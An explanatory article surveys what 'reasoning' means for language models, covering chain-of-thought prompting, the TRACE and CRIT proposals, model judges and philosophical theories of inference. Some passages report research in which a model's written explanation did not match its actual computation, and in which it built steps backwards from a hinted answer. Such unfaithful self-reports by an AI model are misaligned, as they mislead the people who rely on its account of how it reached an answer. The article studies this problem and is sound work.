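# What counts as reasoning in language models, and how elicitation methods change it

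## What "reasoning" can mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on enormous collections of writing and continues text. Researchers routinely say that these models "reason", and since 2024 developers have sold some of them as "reasoning models", but people use the word in different ways. Some mean that a model gets hard questions right. Others mean that it works through steps, gives good reasons for its answers, or makes inferences as a thinking person does. A model might do one of these without the others, so evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

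### How a model produces text, and how people draw more out of it

The unit of text is the token: a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, attaches it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

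$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the text after *k* rounds, *M* is the model and $\oplus$ means "attach to the end". The starting text, $S_0$, is the prompt: the user's question, plus any instructions, examples or documents that come with it.

Only the text carries information from one round to the next. (Models store some intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the tokens.) Levy and colleagues compare this to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard who forgets everything every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down partial results. They might also do several calculations in their head before adding a word, or use private abbreviations, and either could easily lead an onlooker to misread the board.

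A language model has only the text so far to work from, so the wording of the prompt matters a great deal. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022), an early survey, gives the standard example. Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have? If the prompt includes a few problems like this with the working written out (2 cans of 3 is 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model writes out its working on the next problem too, and it answers more problems correctly. Adding "Let's think step by step", with no examples, has a similar effect. Researchers call the intermediate steps a chain of thought.

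Chain-of-thought prompting is an elicitation method, meaning a way of prompting, training or arranging models that draws out answers or arguments they would not otherwise give. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses "elicitation" similarly, to mean bringing out a model's full capabilities. Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour), so a better score after a better prompt comes from the same model. Developers make a reasoning model by training, which does change the parameters. They train the model, usually with rewards for right answers, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Other elicitation methods fetch documents for the model to use, have it criticise its own answer, or have several models argue with each other.

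### Four uses of the word

Test scores are the easiest thing to measure. Huang and Chang list benchmarks of school arithmetic, common sense and symbol manipulation, and they found that most studies reported only how often the final answer was right, without checking the working. They argue that a program of crude rules of thumb could score very well on many benchmarks of the time, and that few people would say such a program reasons.

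Psychologists and logicians more often have a process in mind. Huang and Chang define reasoning as thinking about something "in a logical and systematic way", using evidence and past experience to reach a conclusion. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define it more simply as drawing conclusions from available information, usually a set of premises. They distinguish reasoning performance, which is how accurate or efficient the conclusions are, from reasoning behaviour, which covers what the system does and expresses while reaching them, and the underlying mechanisms. Models in 2023 could reach correct conclusions without working through the steps. In a study of logic puzzles that Mondorf and Plank describe, GPT-4 and its predecessors replaced multi-step working with shortcuts matched to familiar patterns. The shortcuts gave right answers on puzzles like those in the training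 data but failed on new or harder ones. In other experiments, models did markedly worse when researchers shuffled the order of the premises, even though the order makes no difference to the logic.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes rewriting a prompt in a way that preserves its logic and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities change. A small change would be reassuring, though Højer concedes that it would show only that the model's output is stable.

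Learning how a model reaches an answer requires examining its internal activity. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the model answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal activity corresponding to Texas with the activity for California, the answer became "Sacramento". So the model was using an intermediate step that it had not written down. This is good evidence of an internal process in one simple case, but it does not test whether the reasons a model *writes* affect its answers.

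"Reasoning" can also refer to the support that reasons give a claim. A claim is the statement an argument is meant to establish, such as a model's answer, and a reason is a statement offered in its favour. Someone who praises the reasoning in a legal opinion usually means that the reasons support the claim, and *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) defines reasoning for AI systems along these lines. Support is a relation between statements, so a proof in a textbook can have it even though the textbook does nothing. A person, a program or another model still has to check whether the reasons support the claim.

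Finally, many philosophers reserve the word "reasoning" for inference, in which a thinker believes certain premises, takes them to support a conclusion, and comes to believe the conclusion for that reason. In this sense, a system without beliefs cannot reason, however good its output. Whether language models qualify is disputed. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) places them somewhere between a random process and a human who reasons to the best explanation. "Inference" also has technical senses that do not require beliefs. In statistics, as Højer notes, it means generalising from a sample, and in machine learning it usually means prediction. Engineers also use it for running a trained model.

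### Definitions that mix the uses

Published definitions often switch between these meanings, sometimes within a sentence. Huang and Chang, for example, define reasoning as a logical and systematic process, then also allow an informal kind that relies on intuition. Højer concludes that what they mean is "not clear at all". That is a little harsh, since Huang and Chang themselves say that the field has no clear definition and warn that a model may be producing a "reasoning-like response" without reasoning. But they define reasoning as a process, while the studies they survey mostly measure whether answers are right, and later work has not closed that gap.

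Some definitions go by the format of the output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) represents reasoning as

$$T, A = M(x, C)$$

where the model *M* receives a prompt *x* and a context *C* and returns intermediate steps *T* and an answer *A*. Nothing in the formula connects *T* to *A*. A model that printed a cake recipe and then the correct sum would satisfy it. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes reasoning, as language researchers use the term, as answering questions that need multi-step generation, and adds in the same sentence that current models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The sentence is consistent only if "reasoning" changes its meaning halfway through.

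Two papers from 2026 continue this mixing. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) starts from human reasoning, which it describes as the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge. However, it defines a reasoning *failure* as any response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness. A model that misremembers the capital of Australia would therefore count as failing at reasoning, even if it drew no conclusion from anything. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning as an ability to transform information in a structured way to derive conclusions, solve problems, generalise "or generate coherent intermediate inferences". Because of the "or", producing fluent steps might be enough to count as reasoning.

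In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that using the word loosely benefits those who do it. Their best example is the 2022 paper that made chain-of-thought famous. Its text concedes that imitating human thought processes "does not answer whether the neural network is actually 'reasoning'", but its title says that chain-of-thought prompting "elicits reasoning". They argue that readers take away the everyday meaning, while the writers can fall back on the narrow one if anyone objects. They base this on foreseeable effects and on what institutions reward, and do not accuse anyone of conscious deceit. The title and text clearly don't match, but examples of usage can't show how many readers were misled.

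### Kinds of support, and a test for it

Reasons can support a claim in different ways, and Huang and Chang give an example of each of the usual types. In deduction, the claim must be true if the reasons are. If all whales are mammals and all mammals have kidneys, then all whales have kidneys. Induction goes from observed cases to a likely conclusion. If every winged creature seen so far has been a bird, then a new creature with wings is probably a bird, though it could turn out to be a bat. In abduction, the conclusion is the best explanation of what someone has observed. If a car will not start and there is a puddle under the engine, then the radiator is probably leaking.

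One test covers all of these. Reasons *R* support a claim *C* when

$$P(C \mid R) > P(C)$$

that is, when the claim is more probable on the assumption that the reasons are true than it was without them. Take some invented numbers for the car. Of 100 cars that will not start, 5 have a leaking radiator. Four of those 5 leave a puddle, and so do 6 of the other 95, 3 because of an oil leak and 3 because of rainwater. Before anyone looks under the engine, the probability of a leaking radiator is 5/100, or 5%. Ten cars have puddles and 4 of them have leaking radiators, so once the puddle is known the probability is 4/10, or 40%. The puddle supports the claim strongly, and a leaking radiator is now the likeliest single explanation. It is still more likely than not that the radiator is fine.

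The puddle is evidence of a leaking radiator only if leaking radiators leave puddles more often than other faults do. That assumption, which the mechanic may never state, is called a warrant.

A successful deduction is the limiting case, where $P(C \mid R) = 1$. But the equation 36 + 59 = 95 is necessarily true, so an ideal calculator would give it probability 1 from the start, and no reason could raise that probability. For sums and proofs, the practical test is whether the answer follows from the written steps by the ordinary rules.

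### One sum, four outputs

The same sum can illustrate three distinct properties. Correctness is whether the claim is true, regardless of the reasons given. Support is whether the reasons, if true, would make the claim certain or more probable. Dependence is whether the model would have answered differently if its written reasons had been different. Researchers can test for dependence by altering the written steps and letting the model continue from there.

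| What the model writes for 36 + 59 | Correct? | Supported? | Dependent on the written steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 14. Write 4, carry 1. 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The answer is 95. | Yes | No | No: it still answers 95 after a researcher alters the steps |
| 6 + 9 = 16. Write 6, carry 1. 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The answer is 96. | No | Yes | Yes: it answers 95 after a researcher corrects the first step |
| The answer is 95. (Later, asked how:) 6 + 9 = 15. Write 5, carry 1. 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. | Yes | Yes | No: the answer came first |
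| 6 + 9 = 15. Write 5, carry 1. 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The answer is 95. | Yes | Yes | Yes: it answers 96 after a researcher changes 15 to 16 and the 5 to 6 |

In the top row, the answer is right but the argument is bad, because its steps lead to 94 instead. Someone grading with an answer key would still give it full marks. The model that answers 96 reaches a wrong answer through a valid argument, one whose conclusion follows from its premises, because one premise is false. A checker who looked only at whether each line follows from the one before would pass it.

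The remaining two rows contain the same argument. It is sound, meaning valid with true premises, and no amount of reading will reveal that it produced the answer in one case and merely accompanied it in the other. The version with the late explanation is close to something that happened. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two paths working in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other fixing its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the 1. The explanation is good arithmetic, but it arrived too late to affect the answer, and it does not match the computation that the researchers observed. (Their method captures only a fraction of what goes on inside the model, even on prompts this short.)

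Writing the steps before the answer doesn't guarantee that they produced it, either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, the model had to find the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead there, so the hint determined the answer even though the steps came first in the text.

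Dependence is also distinct from faithfulness, which is whether the written reasons report what produced the answer. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a simple program in place of a language model. The program computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It writes each number ten too high (11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52) and subtracts the ten whenever it uses one. The final answer, 42, depends on the written numbers, because changing an earlier one makes the program go wrong. But a reader who took those numbers at face value would misunderstand every step of the calculation.

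## A proposal that reasoning is support between reasons and claims

In July 2026, Chang and Chang turned the idea of reasoning as support into TRACE (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence), a proposal for how AI systems should record their arguments. As part of this proposal, they argue that chain-of-thought, retrieval, self-critique and debate do not define reasoning, and that each of these elicitation methods is useful "only insofar as it improves the support relation" between a claim and its reasons.

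The underlying idea appears earlier in *understanding what reasoning is* (2016), a blog post about drawing arguments as diagrams. It describes reasoning, in one sense, as a set of claims with logical relationships. It also points out that the arrows in such a diagram are the reader's interpretation, because the text often does not specify which statement supports which. This matters when a model draws the arrows, because they then reflect the model's interpretation of the text.

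The "only" in the thesis goes too far. Someone who needs a correct sum benefits from any method that produces more correct sums, even if the written steps lead to a different answer. The thesis is more plausible where nobody can check the answer directly and people can judge it only by the reasons given. Chang and Chang are mainly concerned with cases of this kind, such as deciding whether an AI system should store a claim in its memory or act on a plan.

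### Scoring an argument with CRIT

TRACE builds on CRIT, the Critical Reading Inquisitive Template, which Chang (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method*, wrote as a series of prompts for OpenAI's GPT-3. Given a document, the user has the model do the following:

1. Find the conclusion, for instance near "therefore" or "in summary".
2. Extract the reasons, which can be theories, evidence or opinions.
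3. Test each link from a reason to the conclusion. The model rates the validity of the argument and the credibility of its source, each from 1 to 10. If the reason is itself a claim from another source, the whole procedure starts again on that source.
4. Look for rival reasons, meaning counterarguments, including ones that the document leaves out.
5. Rate the rival reasons in the same way.
6. Combine the ratings into one score.
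7. Justify each rating.
8. Reconsider the argument in a different setting, such as another decade or continent.

The scoring rule is

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{|R \cup R'|} \sum_{r \in R \cup R'} \gamma_r \times \theta_r$$

where *R* is the set of reasons, *R′* is the set of rival reasons, $\gamma_r$ is the validity rating and $\theta_r$ is the credibility rating, both as fractions of 10. In words, multiply validity by credibility for each reason and take the average.

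Chang's example is a textbook passage arguing for regulation of advertising aimed at children. GPT-3 found three reasons and one rival:

| Reason | Validity | Credibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers blur the line between shows and ads | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Children may not tell ads from shows or understand cost | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Ads often promote unhealthy food | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
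| Rival: such rules are hard to put into practice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

Chang reports a high score of 75%, which is the average of the first three products (2.26 / 3). This average leaves out the rival, which Chang dismisses for its low validity. The rule as printed includes the rival and gives 2.62 / 4, or 65.5%.

A worse problem is that the printed rule *adds* rival reasons. If GPT-3 had generated an objection and rated it 10 out of 10 on both counts, the score would have risen to 3.26 / 4, or 81.5%. Chang describes the rule as a weighted sum, and negative weights for rivals would fix this, but the formula contains none. Because the rule takes an average, a fourth supporting reason with ratings of 5 and 5 would lower the original 75% to about 63%, although a modest extra reason shouldn't weaken a case. The rule also handles deduction badly, because it rates each link separately. "All whales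 are mammals" does little by itself to show that whales have kidneys, but combined with "all mammals have kidneys" it proves that they do.

The ratings are also questionable. GPT-3 gave the sources behind the three supporting reasons 8 or 9 out of 10 for credibility, but the passage cites no sources. Chang notes, about a similar example, that the reliability of GPT-3's credibility ratings "remains to be validated". The pilot study compares sending the prompts one at a time with sending them all together. It does not report how often GPT-3's ratings matched a careful human reader's, so a CRIT score is only one model's rating of how well the reasons support the claim.

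### What TRACE takes from four theories

TRACE keeps CRIT's questions but no longer rates the quality of reasoning with a single number. Chang and Chang say no such number exists, though they define summary scores that measure only compliance with a stated policy. A TRACE record is a structured file with fields for the claim, its type, the reasons, the warrants, the evidence, the objections, whatever is missing, and a verdict (accept, accept with qualifications, revise, defer or reject). The type of claim comes first because it determines which standard applies. A proof has to be valid, a generalisation needs an adequate sample, and a policy recommendation needs a comparison with the alternatives.

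Several of the fields in a TRACE record come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 divided an argument into six parts. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda (the grounds), so presumably (the qualifier) Harry is a British subject (the claim). People born in Bermuda generally are British subjects (the warrant) because of certain statutes (the backing), unless both parents were aliens (the rebuttal). Most everyday arguments include only the claim and the grounds, so a TRACE record marks each part as stated, elicited by asking the source, reconstructed by the evaluator, absent, or contradicted. These labels keep an evaluator from repairing a bad argument and then crediting the source for the repairs.

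Douglas Walton and colleagues catalogued about sixty common patterns of argument, each with critical questions about its weak points. For an argument that appeals to an expert, the questions include whether the person is an expert in the relevant field and whether other experts agree. For an argument from correlation to cause, they include whether a third factor could produce both and whether the cause could run the other way. Once evaluators have identified the pattern, they have a list of objections to check.

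To work out which arguments survive objections and replies, Chang and Chang use a method that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. An argument stands if every argument that attacks it is defeated by one that stands. Suppose B attacks A, C attacks B, and nothing attacks C. Then C stands and defeats B, so A stands too. A program can compute this from the list of attacks without interpreting the arguments, so the result is only as accurate as the list.

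Chang and Chang borrow a distinction between three kinds of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Questions about association ask what goes together in observed cases. Questions about intervention ask what would happen if someone changed something. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Data about association cannot answer a question about intervention without further assumptions, and Chang and Chang use the term "rung collapse" for the mistake of treating it as if it could. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports how often models make this mistake on 1,360 questions about interventions. Every model tested made it at least sometimes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had the lowest rate, at 0.9%.

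### One sentence about music lessons

Chang and Chang use one sentence to show how the parts fit together: students who take music lessons do better in maths tests, so schools should fund music to raise maths scores.

They first confirm that the sentence contains an argument, then fill in Toulmin's parts. The grounds are the gap in test scores. The unstated warrant is that the gap exists because music training improves maths, and that schools should fund whatever improves maths. The sentence includes no backing or exceptions.

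Next they split it into a statistical claim (music students score higher), a causal claim (funding lessons would raise scores) and a policy claim (schools should fund them). Walton's questions reveal gaps between these claims that the sentence doesn't address. Richer or more involved parents might account for both the lessons and the higher scores. Schools might steer students who are good at maths towards music. Maths tutoring might raise scores more cheaply.

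In Pearl's terms, the sentence gives *P*(high score | lessons), the proportion of high scorers among students who take lessons. To evaluate the policy, we need *P*(high score | *do*(lessons)), the proportion there would be if schools assigned the lessons. These can differ widely. Suppose 80 of 100 students from richer homes take lessons, and 20 of 100 from poorer homes. Suppose also that lessons have no effect, so 80% of richer students and 40% of poorer students score highly with or without them. Then 72 of the 100 students with lessons score highly (64 richer and 8 poorer), compared with 48 of the 100 without (16 richer and 32 poorer), a gap of 24 percentage points. But 120 of the 200 students would score highly whether schools gave lessons to everyone or to nobody.

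A debate stage then looks for further objections. It draws on the earlier systems *SocraSynth* (2024), which pairs CRIT's scores with a panel of model judges, and EVINCE, which tracks how much the debaters disagree. In the example, the objections are confounding by family background, reverse causation, and experiments that found no effect of music training on academic results. A supporter replies that some studies control for income, but those controls are only partial, so the confounding objection stands. The other two also stand, so the original argument is defeated under Dung's rule.

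In the final record, the statistical claim is accepted provisionally, if the data support it. The causal claim is deferred, and the record lists what would settle it, such as random assignment of lessons. The policy claim is rejected as stated. Chang and Chang suggest replacing it with the more modest claim that music programmes may be worth funding for their musical benefits, but not on the promise of better maths.

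The three separate verdicts are better than a single score, but the middle one, "defer", is odd. The record lists experimental evidence on the causal claim as still needed, although the surviving objections already include experiments that point against that claim. If those studies are too weak to count for much, they shouldn't help to defeat the argument, and if they are strong enough to count against the claim, "probably false" would be a better verdict.

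The example also shows that TRACE requires more of a reason than raising a claim's probability. The score gap slightly supports the causal claim, since a gap is more likely if lessons work than if they don't, but TRACE's verdicts depend on whether the support is good enough for that type of claim. Someone has to choose that threshold, and Chang and Chang treat thresholds and weights as policy decisions that a system should declare.

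Chang and Chang wrote this example to illustrate their design. The paper offers a schema and reports no performance results. Its second example is also an illustration, with numbers that they say are made up. In it, a flood-rescue system refuses to send a boat based on a forecast with a success value of 0.92, because the record shows that the forecast has little support. They also specify in advance some results that would count against their proposal. The eight stages of their procedure would be unjustified if a single model call could fill in the whole record equally well at a similar cost. If an AI agent that has to write records does no better than an identical agent that doesn't, then the records are useless.

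### Getting the argument out of the text

TRACE works only if someone can turn ordinary prose into claims, reasons and links, and two other projects have tested how well language models do this. In *Reasoning is about giving reasons*, written in 2021, Shah and Roth (2025) trained a small language model, T5, to convert single sentences into logical statements. For example, "Nice people are usually round in shape" becomes the rule that if someone is nice, that person is round. A conventional logic program then works out what follows from the combined statements.

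T5's extractions matched the reference versions exactly for 95.9% of items about family relationships and for more than 99% on a set of general facts and rules. On questions that needed up to five steps of deduction, Shah and Roth's combined system got every answer right, although its training sentences came from problems that needed at most three. Two systems that used a language model for the whole task got about 99%. When crowdworkers had paraphrased the sentences, those two systems did better, scoring 99.1% and 98.4% against the combined system's 97.8%. The combined system's accuracy on the paraphrased sentences fell from 99.6% on questions that needed no deduction to 87.3% on those that needed four steps, presumably because a badly converted sentence is more likely to affect the answer when the chain is longer.

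The logic program takes only the extracted statements as input, so its answer must depend on them, and if a person corrects one, the answer changes accordingly. The proof can also make a warrant explicit. Suppose the text says that Mary has a heart of gold, and that she is rich if she has gold. A system that treats "has a heart of gold" and "has gold" as equivalent will conclude that Mary is rich, but the proof will list that equivalence as a step, so a reader can find the error. The method has considerable limits, however. It handles one sentence at a time and does not treat quantifiers such as "all" and "some" as logical terms, and most of the test sentences came from templates.

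Philosophical prose is harder. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) uses arguments from three encyclopedia articles on ethics. One argument concerns a machine that guarantees its user a lifetime of pleasure. The argument is that refusing the machine would be irrational if pleasure were all that mattered, but refusing is not irrational, so pleasure is not the only thing with intrinsic value. A model has to supply the conclusion from the premises in forward questions, and the premises from the conclusion in backward questions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the answers with a reference list.

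The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's claims that match the list) with recall (the share of the list that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Twelve frontier models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect. Every model scored higher on backward questions than on forward ones, by about 0.08 on average.

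Kierans and colleagues showed that much of the shortfall in these scores came from the format. The prompt asked for *all* the conclusions that the premises support, but the reference list had only one. A model that lists four conclusions, including the one on the list, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.4. A model that splits "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two claims can score zero. In follow-up tests on five models, telling the model how many premises to find raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on backward questions from 0.51 to 0.66. With the best prompt for each model, chosen after seeing the results, all five scored 0.65 to 0.68. Using the same improved prompt for all five is a fairer comparison, and it raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58.

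Removing the source passage barely lowered scores and often raised them, which suggests that the models already knew these famous arguments. So a high score on this benchmark might reflect memory, while formatting might explain a low one. The benchmark also has no human baseline. The reference arguments all came from one model, Qwen3.7-Max, and human reviewers rejected about a third of them without adding any. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with one model's reading of the text, as judged by another model.

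### Lookup tables and silent computation

Defining reasoning as support has two awkward consequences. First, a program could search a huge lookup table that contains a sound argument for every question anyone will ask, and print the matching argument. Every argument it prints is a case of reasoning under this definition, even though the program only searches. Second, a system that works through several steps internally and prints only "Austin" has given no reasons, so there is no support to assess, however good the computation was.

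A defender of the proposal can accept both consequences. An editor can decide whether to publish a proof without knowing how its author found it. Similarly, a system can decide whether to store a particular claim by looking at the argument for it and ignoring where the claim came from. Chang and Chang mostly have decisions like this in mind.

That reply works for one argument at a time, but it doesn't help anyone predict how the system will handle the next question. A real table has gaps, and a thousand good arguments from inside it are no evidence about a question it lacks. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system for new problems needs to know how it produces its arguments, which the definition deliberately leaves out. Chang and Chang do propose removing key evidence from a record to see whether the verdict changes. This tests whether the evaluator's verdict depends on that evidence,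 but it doesn't show whether the model that gave the original answer ever used the reasons it wrote down.

Philosophers who reserve "reasoning" for inference also object that support between statements doesn't settle what to believe. A thinker who notices that certain premises lead to an absurd conclusion still has to decide whether to accept the conclusion or drop a premise, and these philosophers count that decision as part of reasoning. This seems right about the everyday word, and it is a good reason for researchers to say "support" when they have measured support.

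### Models as judges of support

Most steps in filling in a TRACE record require a judgment from a language model or a person. Chang and Chang argue that language models are unreliable reasoners, which invites the objection that the unreliable model is auditing itself. They answer that the schema turns "an unreliable *generator* into a checkable *proposer*". A model's output goes into labelled fields, where programs, repeated tests and people can check it, and nothing takes lasting effect until it passes. They do not assume that the model-run stages are reliable, and they require users to measure their reliability.

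The answer works for part of the record. A program can check whether a proof of a formal statement is valid, compute which arguments survive a list of attacks, and use a causal diagram to determine whether the data are enough to answer a question about intervention. But someone must first write the formal statement, the list and the diagram, and in TRACE a model often does this. Chang and Chang acknowledge that their automatic checks verify "field consistency, not field truth". A model that invents evidence can therefore fill in a record that passes them all.

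How well models judge support is therefore a question for experiments. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) had GPT-4o check other models' working using criteria from CRIT, without access to the right answers. In one case, a model had worked out that 20 + 25 = 45 but gave the user's suggested answer, 50. GPT-4o pointed out the mismatch and the model corrected itself. Over 500 school maths problems, misleading hints of this kind cut the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 96.2% to 90.2%, and after the audit it was 96.6%. This gain in accuracy fits the idea that checking support is useful. But the comparison was with a single unaudited attempt, and in the published example the auditor also told the model not to give priority to outside hints. Some of the gain may have come from a second try, or from that instruction.

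The audit helped much less on causal questions. Its most detailed version changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +9.7 percentage points, depending on the model. In 51 cases, no version of the audit helped any model. The working was well organised but led to the wrong answer, so checking for mismatches between the steps and the conclusion revealed none.

The choice of judge also changed the results. Chang and Geng used both GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2 to judge the same set of responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 17.1% of its correct answers under criticism according to GPT-4o, but 33.3% according to GPT-5.2. Criticism helped the model more than it hurt when GPT-4o was the judge, and hurt more than it helped when GPT-5.2 was.

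Other studies have found specific biases in model judges. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked a database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. It still gave the transfer a failing grade because its instructions included a false assessment from a supposed expert, and the score fell from 0.99 to 0.70. Model judges also tend to favour their own outputs over other models' outputs, a bias that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference. Self-preference is a direct problem for any system in which one model writes both the argument and the record.

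Model judges agree moderately with people. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared pairs of arguments on one topic, and a model judge sided with the majority 72.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Kierans and colleagues' judge scored about 0.52 for agreement with a human rater, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the people in the first study were choosing the better argument, and people can prefer an argument whose reasons don't support its claim.

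The objection is not fatal, because people have biases too, and courts and journals manage them by having one person check another. But the checks in TRACE need to come from outside the model being examined, and *RAudit* shows that using a different model is not enough to settle the verdict.

### Whether reasoning is "in" the model

Chang and Chang make a second, bolder claim, that reasoning is "not in the language model". They argue that training on text teaches a model which words go together, which is association rather than causation, and that chain-of-thought and reinforcement learning change what the model writes without changing this basic operation. They also say the model has no explicit mechanisms for the tools of argument theory, such as warrants, attack graphs and Pearl's *do*.

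The definition doesn't support that conclusion. If reasoning is a relation between statements, it isn't located in anything that produces statements, including a mathematician's brain. On this reading, the claim is true but not specific to language models.

The claim would be more interesting if it meant that models can't produce well-supported arguments. On this definition, we would test that by examining the arguments themselves. If a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs) accepts a proof that a model wrote, then the reasons support the claim, however the model produced the proof.

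The claim might instead be about the process inside the model, and most of the three-step argument reads that way. In that case the definition doesn't help, because it was meant to set process aside. The argument also infers too quickly what the model computes from how developers train it. A system that learns to predict text about arithmetic might do so by memorising sums or by learning to add, and the training goal doesn't determine which. The lack of a labelled attack graph doesn't show much either, since people don't appear to have one.

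In places, Chang and Chang fall back on a narrower claim. They accept that researchers have found structure inside trained models, including signs of planning ahead, but they say that training does not guarantee correct causal reasoning and that whatever structure exists cannot be inspected as claims and warrants. This is a reasonable case for keeping external records, but it is much weaker than the claim that the model doesn't reason, and they don't always keep to the narrower claim. They open their discussion of chain-of-thought and reinforcement learning with "Both help" and conclude, two paragraphs later, that if the mechanism does not support reasoning, such patches "bear no fruit".

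## The dispute over whether a model makes inferences

An inference is something a thinker does, unlike support, which is a relation between statements. In an example from Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012), someone wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. They know that if it rained last night, the streets are wet. They conclude that the streets are wet and choose their shoes accordingly.

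According to Boghossian, inference involves more than two beliefs causing a third. The thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. Smithies quotes this requirement, called the taking condition, in order to reject it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*. The second half of the condition requires the concluding belief to depend on the thinker's view that the premises support it, rather than on any written steps.

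In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris traces the taking condition to the logician Gottlob Frege and defends it by comparing two kinds of mistake. People judge each other's moods from their faces without knowing how they do it, and misreading a face is more like falling for an optical illusion than like reasoning badly. But when someone makes a bad inference, we can fairly criticise them as hasty or biased. The taking condition explains this difference, because an inference reflects the thinker's own view of the evidence.

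The condition may lead to a regress. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing a rule that anyone who may believe *p* and *if p then q* may also believe *q*. To apply this rule to the rain and the streets, the thinker has to reason that the rule covers cases of this form, that this is such a case, and therefore that they may believe the streets are wet. But this is another inference of the same form, so it would require applying the rule again, and so on. Boghossian responds that rule-following is a basic capacity that can't be analysed further. Valaris keeps the condition but drops the appeal to rules. Smithies and Wright (2012) would drop the condition, and Smithies' reason is that it can't explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. Boghossian later conceded that quick inferences like the one about the rain don't seem to involve an explicit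 state of taking.

A language model that writes "therefore" hasn't shown that it meets the taking condition. People often use the word when they argue, so a model that had learned only where it usually appears would write it too. The condition's defenders disagree about what taking is, which makes it hard to say what better evidence would be.

### Theories that ask less of the reasoner

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, start from psychology and argue that people often infer without noticing. Suppose you are absorbed in a book when your apartment door opens and shuts. Your landlord comes in more often than your roommate, but you know the landlord is abroad. A moment later you find yourself believing that your roommate is home, whereas association alone would have suggested the landlord.

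They also cite an experiment from 2012 in which people read a sentence of the form "if *p* then *q*" and then saw *p* for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice it. This primed them for *q*, but flashing *q* instead did not prime them for *p*, even though the sentence had mentioned both. A simple association between *p* and *q* should have primed people in both directions.

On their account, a transition from one mental state to another is an inference if both states have a sentence-like structure with definite parts, the system has a built-in rule that links the states because of that structure, and nothing else intervenes to cause the transition. For example, a system with the rule "if X is an *adjective noun*, then X is a *noun*" will go from thinking that Bertha is a brown cow to thinking that Bertha is a cow, and it will treat red barns the same way. The rule has to concern form alone,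 so a fixed routine that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" does not count.

A system can have such a rule and still break it often because of limited memory or damage, as long as it would follow the rule without that interference. This allowance is reasonable for people, but it makes the theory hard to test on language models, because a wrong answer could mean either that the model lacks the rule or that it has the rule and something interfered.

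*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes a theory by the philosopher Cameron Buckner in which inference doesn't require rules. Lions rarely hunt giraffes because a giraffe's kick is dangerous, but the lions in one game reserve have learned that they can safely attack a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed. When a lioness sees a giraffe in the sand, she judges that the situation is like the earlier ones and attacks. Buckner counts this judgment of similarity as an inference, and he considers inference a refined form of association. On this view, a language model that has learned similarities from an enormous amount of text could plausibly make inferences.

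### An argument that models don't think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue for a negative answer in two steps. Applied to language models generally, the argument is:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is about the premises. Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the premise beliefs entail or confirm the conclusion belief, a relation close to "support" as the term is used in this reference.

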